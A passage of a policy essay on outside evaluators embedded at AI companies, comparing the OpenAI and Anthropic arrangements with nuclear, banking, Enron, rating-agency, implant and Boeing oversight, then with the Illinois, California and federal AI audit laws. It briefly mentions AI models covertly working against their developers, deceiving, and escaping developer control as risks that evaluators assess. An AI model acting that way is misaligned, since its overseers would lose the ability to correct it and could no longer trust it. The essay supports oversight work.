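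OpenAI's agreements followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. Apollo will look at whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The agreements with Apollo and Transluce are the easiest to compare with Anthropic's, because both organisations have published many of the terms.

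| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | The Forum's September letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Equal to that of senior employees who do comparable work |
| Duration | Ongoing, by the chief executive's pledge | Four months | Six weeks | No minimum |
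| Publication | METR publishes, without a company veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI | Full editorial control for the evaluator |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Time-limited, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property |

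OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce, the evaluator, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but suspects that the company is backing away from Altman's pledge. Transluce plans a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, which would be a good test of that suspicion.

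The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging of Transluce's terms. The main argument for embedding evaluators is that dangers can arise before a model is released. Transluce will examine at least one unreleased model, but its public report can cover only released ones. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The committee could act on those findings, but readers of the public report won't be able to tell whether it should have.

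Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes "meta-transparency", Apollo's right to explain publicly what conditions it worked under and what it could not assess. Transluce has a similar right and will report which of its requests for access OpenAI declined. These rights help protect against dependence, because a company that hides evidence has to let the evaluator say so, which discourages hiding it. They protect less against familiarity, because an evaluator can only report a limit that it noticed and minded. An evaluator that had come to find a restriction reasonable might mention it only briefly.

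Apollo's agreement also has an unusual rule that Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. OpenAI may have a good reason for this, since one employee can be mistaken about what the company does. But the rule gives the company control over the kind of evidence that makes working on site valuable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

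OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who come on site, and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. This screening could keep out someone with close friends at the company or a known critic, and an outsider would struggle to tell which had happened.

When Transluce disagrees with OpenAI, it goes first to a contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also take a concern directly to the committee. This is close to the "prompt and unfiltered communication" with company boards that the AI Evaluator Forum called for. It does not include the government body that Charnock and colleagues propose eventually adding.

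Transluce's published terms include no rule about when OpenAI may end the pilot early. Early termination may not matter much in such a short pilot, because OpenAI can more easily decline to arrange another. Even if its contract guarantees all six weeks, an evaluator that hopes for broader access in 2027 has a reason to be agreeable in December 2026. An ongoing arrangement like METR's at Anthropic avoids regular renewals, but a company can still withdraw part of the work, as Anthropic did when it dropped METR's check of how the company divided its computing power. The Forum wants protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report, but neither would oblige a company to invite the evaluator back.

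OpenAI does fairly well on variety of viewpoints, with four assessors to the three that Anthropic has named, though the assessors mostly have separate tasks. The FDA study suggested that an inspector's familiarity does less harm when someone else also inspects the same plant, but a specialist in models' internal workings can't correct METR's reading of a training run that only METR has examined. The letter's signatories want evaluators to report how their conclusions differ, which requires at least two of them to have examined the same thing.

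OpenAI's programme also has some familiar conflicts of interest. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on research that tested the company's training against scheming, and it will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion. Accountants would ask whether this creates a self-review threat. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

The letter deserves somewhat less weight as a standard, partly because the heads of several evaluation organisations signed it and would gain work if companies adopted it. Two signatories, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, also helped write the GovAI paper, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation. Still, under most of the letter's conditions, companies would give up control, and it's hard to see how that would leave the public worse off.

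Better terms would not remove the need to trust an evaluator's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing AI companies' safety, because the science is young and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Evaluators then have to offer their own judgement. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, responded to METR's access at Anthropic by calling for tests that others could repeat, as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would also help against familiarity, because an evaluator without friends at the company could run them again.

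### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, who have to decide how frank to be. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over information they had allegedly shared with METR.

OpenAI first said that the researchers had violated its protocols for sensitive material, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On 9 October it added that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust". But the researchers say that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that they also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

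Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have permission to work with an evaluator and still pass on something the permission didn't cover. A company that holds dangerous technical secrets needs rules about who may share them, and it can't waive those rules whenever the recipient is a nonprofit. Without the results of OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't judge whether the three shared more than they were allowed to or the company punished them for being too helpful.

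The effect on other employees may not depend on who was right. Someone at OpenAI who is unsure whether a document is too sensitive to show an evaluator now has a strong reason not to show it, and the evaluator won't know what it missed. The Forum's letter calls for candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but its protection from retaliation covers the evaluators and doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. A written list of what employees may share, agreed with the evaluator in advance, would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who answer questions.

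### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Supporters of embedding often point to industries that already do it. Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear power and banking, among others, and Dario Amodei used bank supervisors as a precedent.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants in 1978. The regulation that Charnock and colleagues cite requires a plant, subject to the usual security and safety procedures, to give a resident inspector immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The AI companies use almost the same phrase. The plant must also provide free office space, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

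Nuclear inspectors also work in the company's building and see its employees every day, but the operator cannot choose them, renegotiate their access or send them away for an unwelcome finding. They work for the government and check the plant against detailed licence conditions. If they find a serious problem, the NRC can fine the operator or order it to shut the reactor down. Federal rules also forbid operators from punishing employees who take safety concerns to the NRC, a protection that would have been relevant to the dispute at OpenAI.

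These rules mostly deal with dependence. The NRC has a separate rule for familiarity, which normally limits an inspector to seven years at one site. This suggests that the NRC did not expect legal authority to keep an inspector detached, though seven years is still long enough for an inspector to become friends with the people there.

The system has also failed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while NRC inspectors worked at the plant. A few months earlier, NRC staff had considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but they let it run into February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that they had done so largely to spare the operator the cost of an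 early shutdown.

That decision is poor evidence against resident inspectors, because off-site NRC managers made it. It does show that an agency with the power to close a plant can still be reluctant to impose the cost of a shutdown. An AI evaluator that discovers a danger days before a release would face a similar temptation to hold back, and would have much less authority.

### Bank examiners at the New York Fed

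Bank supervisors are a closer comparison, because a bank's risks are often hard to see and its staff understand them better than the examiners do. Federal law allows examiners of national banks to look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The Federal Reserve has similar powers over the companies that own banks, and its New York branch supervises several of the largest.

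After the financial crisis, New York Fed president William Dudley asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the Fed's supervisors had not done more to prevent the crisis. Beim interviewed Fed staff and reported in 2009 that supervisors had been too deferential to banks, which made them less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. One employee described seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting work. Beim also found that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and that the search for consensus could weaken a finding before it reached anyone who might act on it. The report recommended hiring experts who were willing to speak up and encouraging them to do so.

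Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs from inside its headquarters. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. In one case, Goldman had agreed to hold some shares for the Spanish bank Santander for a fee, which helped Santander look stronger to its regulators. The head of the Fed's team at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady". When the team discussed how to question Goldman about it, one colleague worried that pressing too hard would discourage the bank from disclosing such things in future.

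That closely resembles METR's worry that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in, although the New York Fed didn't need an invitation.

Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the Fed dismissed her in 2012 after about seven months. She sued, saying the Fed had fired her for refusing to change her finding. The Fed denied this and said she had performed poorly. A judge dismissed the case on a point of law, without deciding who was right about Goldman. Segarra chose what to record and had a dispute with her employer, so the extracts may make her colleagues look worse than they usually were. But Beim had described the same deference two years before she arrived, based on interviews with many more people.

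The Fed's legal powers did not prevent this deference, because examiners still depended on the bank's goodwill for information, though not for entry to the building. An examiner can demand any document, but has to know that it exists. Banks volunteer much of what supervisors learn, and they can become less forthcoming without breaking any law. AI evaluators with a legal right of access would have the same problem, since a company could answer every question truthfully without mentioning an important training run.

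The powers also belonged to the Fed, not to individual examiners. Segarra could not act against Goldman unless her managers agreed, and the Fed, not Goldman, dismissed her. An evaluation organisation can soften its staff's findings in the same way, especially if its leaders have known the company's leaders for years. A law that protected METR from Anthropic would not protect a METR employee from a manager who thought a finding too harsh.

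AI evaluators have one advantage over the Fed's examiners, which is that outsiders can scrutinise their reports. Bank examination reports are confidential, so examiners could defer to a bank for years without outsiders noticing. The public heard the conversations about Santander only because someone had recorded them. METR, Apollo and Transluce publish reports, and other experts can criticise what the evaluators choose to emphasise. The more a developer can redact from those reports, the smaller this advantage becomes.

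## What a legal mandate changes and what it leaves alone

The New York Fed's examiners had legal powers that METR lacks, and at least one of them still worried about pressing a bank too hard. Many people nevertheless expect a mandate, meaning a legal duty on developers to undergo outside evaluation, to make AI evaluators tougher. In *Send Them In*, Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that the US government should place evaluators such as METR inside the leading companies. Leicht accepts that evaluators' familiarity with these companies makes them less adversarial, but considers this a much bigger problem while companies can choose whether to have an evaluator. Leicht expects that under a mandate evaluators "can afford to erode their existing familiarity as their official authority increases".

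### The argument and its gap

The argument has three steps:

1. Evaluators go easy on a company because they fear losing access to it.
2. A mandate takes away the company's option of having no evaluator.
3. Evaluators therefore stop being afraid and have no more reason to go easy.

Evaluators depend on companies' goodwill, as METR's footnote about the Hugging Face investigation showed. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that developers often deny full access to organisations that have no relationship with them. A SecureBio staff member, commenting on the LessWrong post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, wanted the US government to mandate testing by organisations like SecureBio, since otherwise each developer would decide whether to arrange it. But fear of losing a company's goodwill is only one reason evaluators can be lenient, and this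 argument doesn't address the others.

A legal mandate doesn't necessarily remove an evaluator's fear of losing the job. The law guarantees that the company will have an evaluator, but not that it will keep the same one. A company that dislikes METR's report can hire someone more lenient the next year and still obey the law, and METR would know this while writing the report.

The leading proposals would leave companies with that choice. The state would license private verification organisations, which would then certify developers. Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically select and pay the organisation that certifies them. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, though the agreement is not a law, as Stan (2026) reports in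 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, responded to the deal by asking who audits the AI auditors. It's a good question, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation.

### Fear of losing access under three regimes

The access model can illustrate this gap with numbers. In the model, an evaluator publishes a damaging finding only if b > qV, where b is the value of publishing, V is the value of continued access, and q is the added chance of losing that access. With the earlier values of b = 3 and V = 10, the evaluator publishes only if q is less than 0.3. The values of q below are also invented.

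| Regime | q | Expected loss, qV | Does the evaluator publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluation | 0.5 | 5 | No |
| Mandate, company chooses the evaluator | 0.4 | 4 | No |
| Mandate, outside body assigns the evaluator | 0.05 | 0.5 | Yes |

The mandate lowers q a little even if the company still chooses its evaluator, because the company has to find a replacement and may face questions about the change. This reduction is too small to alter the evaluator's decision. Assignment by an outside body lowers q enough to alter it, because the company can no longer replace an evaluator whose report it dislikes. A small risk remains, since the company might still persuade the assigning body to send someone else.

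A mandate could also change the other two quantities. Evaluation that the law requires every year is steadier work than an occasional invitation, so V would probably rise. Suppose a law cut q to 0.2 by making companies explain any change of evaluator, but the guaranteed work raised V to 20. The expected loss would still be 4, so the evaluator would still keep quiet.

On the other hand, b might rise, because publishing a damaging report would do more good if a regulator had to act on it. If b rose from 3 to 5, the evaluator would publish even where the company chooses its evaluator, since 5 is more than 4. This is the most favourable reading of Leicht's point about official authority. But a report with legal consequences would also harm the company more, giving it a stronger reason to replace a strict evaluator. If that raised q above 0.5, the evaluator would again withhold the finding.

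Leicht's short-term plan is weaker than a statute. Because Congress may not act in time, Leicht would have the White House tell developers that it wants evaluators inside, and call a company when something looks wrong. Developers might well comply, since they want to stay on good terms with the administration. The evaluators would then depend on the administration too. Their influence would last only as long as officials stayed interested, and they would have a reason to avoid findings that embarrassed those officials. Leicht acknowledges that the plan leaves a lot to the executive, but defends it as the best available option.

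### Familiarity under a mandate

Leicht writes that evaluators could "afford" to erode their familiarity, which treats it as something they maintain on purpose. Some of it may be deliberate, since an evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to be friendly, and a mandate could remove that need. But passing a law doesn't make people more sceptical of a friend's explanation.

In the earlier example, the evaluator with friends at the company recognised only 60% of its serious dangers, and having an outside body assign the evaluator would not raise that figure. Leicht concedes that the "social capture risk remains" whatever the incentives, and suggests rotating evaluators, having more of them, and giving the government some ability to oversee them.

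A mandate could also make familiarity worse by guaranteeing a long relationship. Leicht imagines evaluators permanently present in OpenAI's cafeteria and internal chat. Suppose that after five years of this they recognise 50% of dangers, down from 60%, but no longer withhold any out of fear. If they used to withhold a third of what they recognised, the public now learns of 50% of the dangers instead of 40%, so the mandate has helped. If they used to withhold only a tenth, the public previously learned of 54%, so the mandate has done harm. The case for a mandate therefore depends partly on how much evaluators withhold now, which nobody has measured.

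Leicht also wants to use existing evaluators because of their rapport with the companies' safety teams. Leicht predicts that employees would go quiet in a chat channel if strangers from a government agency joined it. That is plausible, but if evaluators become more adversarial, as hoped, employees might go quiet around them too. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, distinguishes adversarial audits, which outsiders do without the company's help, from cooperative ones with deep access. The New York Fed's experience with banks suggests that cooperative audits need employees' goodwill even where the law guarantees access.

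### The powers a mandate may contain

People often discuss a mandate as if it were a single thing that a law either includes or leaves out. It is better to think of it as several separate powers and duties, any of which a law may omit:

- **The duty to be examined.** The law has to specify which companies it covers, what the examiner looks at and how often. In comments to the NTIA, Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, while the accounting firm PwC proposed only that companies disclose any third-party assurance or explain that they had none.
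- **Rights of access.** An examiner may be able to demand documents, question staff, test unreleased models or arrive unannounced, or may see only what the company provides.
- **Choice of examiner.** The company, its board, a regulator or some other body may make the choice.
- **Payment.** The company may pay the examiner directly, or the money may come from a levy or from taxes.
- **Protection from dismissal.** This can cover the examining organisation, the individuals who work for it, or both.
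- **The recipient of the report.** A report that goes only to the company's managers has much less effect than one that also goes to a regulator or the public.
- **Liability for false assurance.** Injured people may be able to sue a negligent examiner, or a professional body may discipline it. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, recommends complaints procedures and, once the insurance market allows, a requirement that AI assurers carry indemnity cover.
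- **Consequences of a bad finding.** A company might have to fix the problem, pay a fine or delay a release, or it might be free to do nothing.

Most of these powers address dependence. Rights of access can slightly reduce the harm from familiarity, because they let an examiner check the records instead of relying on a friend's word, but the examiner still has to choose to check. Liability may make examiners more careful, but it won't remove a bias they don't know they have. None of the powers would directly make an examiner less sympathetic to the company.

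Other industries have tried various combinations of these powers. The four failures below show how an examination can go wrong when a law requires or relies on it. They can't show how often mandated examinations fail, because audits that work don't lead to inquiries.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Federal securities law already required companies like Enron to have their financial statements audited (Congressional Research Service, 2002). Enron, an energy trader audited by Arthur Andersen, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001.

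The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2002), in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*, reported that Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Enron called the combination "an integrated audit". Andersen had helped design some of the complicated deals it then audited, including the Raptors, which were meant to protect Enron against investment losses but relied on Enron's own shares. When Andersen finally decided that the accounting it had advocated for the Raptors broke the rules, the correction reduced shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

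Some people at Andersen had recognised the danger. Carl Bass, who worked in the unit that advised other auditors on difficult questions, began objecting to Enron's accounting in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. One dispute was over a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to record on a deal with the video chain Blockbuster. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quotes an Andersen executive's handwritten note: "Client sees need to replace Carl." Andersen removed Bass from Enron work in March 2001. A month earlier, it had considered whether to keep Enron as a client, and an internal email reported by CNN Money (2002) listed possible fees of $100 million as a primary consideration.

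This looks mainly like dependence, because Andersen kept approving accounts that worried its own staff. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, replied that Enron brought in "a fraction of 1 percent of our fees", according to the trade publication CFO. That was true of the 2000 fees, as the firm had revenues of about $10 billion. But a partner whose career depends on one client can need that client far more than the firm does. Familiarity may also have contributed. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen, and one Enron director, Lord Wakeham, had worried that Andersen was too close to management. There was also a self-review threat, since a harsh audit would have criticised Andersen's own advice. An inquiry by Enron's board concluded that Andersen had failed in its professional duties. An Andersen partner dismissed this as "nothing more than a self-review", according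 to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). That was a reasonable complaint about a board investigating its own company, but it also applied to Andersen, which had audited deals it helped to design.

Bass and Andersen both lacked protection from dismissal. The law also left the choice of auditor to the company. The audit committee of Enron's board should have overseen the company's relationship with Andersen, but its members had almost no contact with the firm outside formal meetings. Senator Susan Collins asked the committee's former chairman whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management. "They would not last very long if they did that," he said. The subcommittee recommended that audit committees hire and fire auditors, and that companies stop buying consulting from their auditors.

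### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. No general law required a security to have one, but many rules restricted banks, insurers and pension funds to assets with high ratings. Congress and regulators had in effect let private companies decide which assets were safe enough for these institutions to hold.

Investors originally bought the ratings, but in 1970 the agencies began charging the companies that issued the securities, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report on the 2008 crash. A bank that put together a mortgage security could therefore choose which agencies to pay, and take its next deal elsewhere if one was too strict. The subcommittee identified this conflict of interest as a significant cause of the inaccurate ratings that Moody's and Standard & Poor's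 gave to mortgage securities. It added that the rules requiring high ratings increased the pressure on agencies to inflate them.

Issuers both chose and paid the rating agencies, and nobody else could correct the problem this created. A statute barred the SEC from overseeing the substance of the agencies' models. In *Ratings Reform*, Coffee lists three causes of the problem, among others: payment by issuers, the small number of agencies, and their "virtual immunity from liability". The agencies could therefore lose business by being strict but faced little legal risk for being lenient.

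The agencies' dependence on issuers for business explains much of this failure, though some of it was honest error. Their models relied on a history in which American house prices had not fallen sharply everywhere at once, and many investors with no reason to flatter the issuers also expected no such fall. Friendship matters less here, because an analyst with no friends at a bank would still have worked for an employer that needed the bank's business.

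The correction did great damage because it came so late. When the agencies cut their ratings in July 2007, they cut a huge number at once. Senate investigators thought these downgrades, perhaps more than any other single event, were the immediate trigger of the crisis, according to Insurance Journal (2011). If a government let AI companies release models based on private certificates, discovering that the certificates were unreliable could similarly affect many models at once.

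### TÜV Rheinland and PIP breast implants

In the European Union, a manufacturer of breast implants needs a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess medical devices. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system from 1997. PIP was secretly filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

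TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced its visits, so staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. It did not examine the company's business records or order tests of the implants during that period. Purchase records might have exposed the fraud, because they would have shown how little approved gel PIP was buying.

European law already allowed notified bodies to make surprise visits, but it didn't clearly require them to, and the examiner didn't use its rights of access. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, although it had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Liability was also uncertain. French appeal courts held TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than a decade after the discovery, while German courts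 rejected claims against it.

This failure happened mostly because PIP deceived its examiner, whose procedure was easy to cheat, rather than because of dependence or familiarity. PIP's freedom to choose and pay its notified body may have made things worse, since a body known for surprise visits could lose customers to a more lenient one, but there is no good evidence that this explains TÜV Rheinland's conduct. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by approving a developer's written safety policy without checking the training records to see whether anyone had followed it.

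### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft before airlines can fly it. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. On the 737 MAX, Boeing engineers made many of the findings on the FAA's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

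Engineers who acted for the FAA used to report directly to it. By the time of the 737 MAX, they reported to managers at Boeing, which also paid them and decided their promotions. In a 2016 company survey later obtained by a congressional committee, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. At least one of these engineers had asked inside Boeing whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the concern didn't reach the FAA. Boeing also made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers later said they hadn't known.

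The engineers had no protection from their employer and no direct contact with the regulator. Both are forms of dependence, and more severe than METR's, since METR's staff don't rely on Anthropic for their salaries. But Boeing also withheld information, a separate failure that would have misled an independent engineer too. Boeing and the FAA may also have shared some framing. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the fault and respond correctly, and the FAA accepted this. The industry had long made this assumption, so the FAA could have held it without pressure from Boeing. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in who could act for it and made it illegal for managers to interfere with those people. These changes address the pressure on engineers but not the assumption about pilots.

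Legal authority did not prevent any of the four failures. In the Enron and Boeing cases, people close to the work had noticed a problem, and stronger protection for them might have exposed it. With the implants, the examiner noticed nothing, so protecting it from dismissal would have achieved little unless someone also made it inspect more thoroughly.

### Box-ticking and the value of a certificate

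Opponents of mandates argue that they produce paperwork instead of scrutiny. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* collects such comments, including a preference for internal assessment over "bureaucratic checklists" and warnings that third-party audits are still immature. Many came from business groups with an obvious interest in avoiding audits, but the PIP case suggests that they have a point. Auditors are harder to deceive when they rely on judgement, but following a checklist protects them from blame, because they can show that they did their job even if the product turns out to be dangerous.

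A shortage of qualified people makes this more likely. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois has passed a law requiring an audit by a profession that doesn't yet exist. If there are too few experts when a deadline arrives, companies will have to hire whoever is available, and people who don't understand training runs can still check paperwork, such as whether a document is signed. Companies can also learn to pass a fixed test. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for how auditors should report their work, warns that companies have strong incentives to game audits and influence how auditors report them, and that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead if the report is selective.

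A mandate also risks creating demand for a certificate regardless of its quality. Opp, Opp and Harris, in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, model this for credit ratings, which both inform investors and determine what regulated institutions may hold. In their model, rules that favour highly rated securities can make ratings more or less informative. But if the legal advantage of a high rating is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and just gives high ratings, because its customers are paying for that advantage.

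A much simpler model shows why. Suppose an examiner can charge a company whatever its certificate is worth. Part of that worth, I, comes from what the certificate tells customers and investors. The rest, R, comes from what the law lets the company do with it, such as release a model. A careful examiner spends c on each company and passes a share p of them. A careless one spends nothing and passes everyone, so its certificates soon tell readers nothing and are worth only R. Being careful pays better only if

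p(I + R) − c > R.

With I = 10, p = 0.6 and c = 2, a certificate that carries a small legal advantage of R = 3 earns the careful examiner 5.8 per company and the careless one 3. If the law raises R to 12, the careful examiner earns 11.2 and the careless one 12, because the careful examiner loses too much by turning companies away. So the larger the legal advantage a certificate carries, the more the law needs some other way to keep examiners honest.

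Insurers might help, because an insurer loses money if a certificate is wrong and so would pay more for an accurate one, which raises I. Freedman and Hadfield support a federal bill for licensed verifiers in Fortune (2026), and they hope that independent verification will become a trusted signal and let insurers price the risk of AI catastrophes. A penalty for carelessness would also help. In the example with R = 12, an expected penalty above 0.8 per company would make carelessness unprofitable. But the expected penalty depends on the chance that someone discovers the carelessness, and that chance is low when the certificate concerns a rare catastrophe.

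## The AI audit laws and bills of 2025 and 2026

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require AI developers to hire an outside auditor. California and New York already required large developers to publish their safety practices, but the yearly independent audit was new (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In September, California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate auditors but do not require any company to be audited. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits nationwide, and a voluntary European code calls for outside evaluation of models.

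SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both use the term independent verification organisation (IVO), meaning a private body that a government has approved to assess AI systems. The four American texts compare as follows:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone have an audit? | Yes, large developers, every year from 2028 | No | No | Yes, large developers, every year; the largest also need continuous assessment by an IVO |
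| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The company, if it wants an assessment | The company, if it has an audit | The developer |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | None guaranteed | None guaranteed, but the report must list gaps | For IVOs, unredacted materials and records at any time |
| Independence | No financial interest in each other; no fee that depends on the result | No dependence on the company or control by it; no fee that depends on the result | No relationship likely to impair objectivity; no audit of one's own work; no job talks during the audit | For auditors, no financial interest; for IVOs, independence from the whole AI industry |
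| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | No rule for assessments; IVOs report yearly on their own methods and funding | The audited company | The public and officials receive a redacted audit report |
| After a bad report | No automatic penalty, but fines for breaking the law or the company's own framework | Nothing | Nothing | Fines of up to $1 million a day; possible suspension of a model |

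### Illinois audits a company against its own framework

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a certain kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

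The auditor checks whether the company has met these requirements. It doesn't have to test a model or judge whether the framework is adequate. For example, the framework must describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the company sets them. If the company promises extra safeguards once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a virus, an auditor could confirm that it kept this promise without asking whether the threshold should have been lower. METR asks that kind of question when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports, but the Act only requires companies to describe how they use such evaluators.

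The Act forbids large developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the audit also covers this ban. An auditor could therefore compare what a company told the public with its internal records. METR did something similar when it read the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report.

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. But the company can require the auditor to read documents on the premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act refers to "materials" and doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to question staff or try out unreleased models.

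The company receives the report first and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, and it must explain the redactions. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive a redacted copy, and the company can still redact the report if they ask for access to it. So the officials who enforce the law may be unable to judge whether a redaction hides something important.

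Illinois defines independence mostly in terms of money. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't ban friends or recent employees of the company from the audit team, but the report must name everyone involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The permitted grounds for redaction would seldom cover a name, so outsiders could look up where the auditors used to work even if the disclosures were poor.

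A damaging report carries no penalty in itself, but it could lead the attorney general to sue a company for breaking its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the same limits apply to a company that refuses to have an audit. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Illinois cannot use the Act to stop a release, and injured people cannot sue under it.

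The Act also protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the outside auditor among those recipients. An employee who gave an auditor a sensitive document could face much the same uncertainty as the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, unless Illinois's general whistleblower law protected the employee.

### California regulates auditors that nobody has to hire

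SB 813, one of California's two September laws, doesn't require any AI developer to engage an IVO or undergo an audit, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The other, AB 1405, sets rules for audits but doesn't require any. The headline of a CBS News story on the two laws, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, is therefore misleading.

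California lawmakers had tried several times to require audits. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, with the results sent to the attorney general. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis, lists this and other attempts and says none had become law. It quotes a letter from four business groups, including the state's Chamber of Commerce, which complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and had no common standards. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit and how.

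California started by organising the auditing profession, and Illinois started by requiring audits. Illinois companies must start hiring auditors in 2028, but California's registry of auditors doesn't have to open until January 2029, so the first Illinois audits will probably go to firms that no state has vetted for this work.

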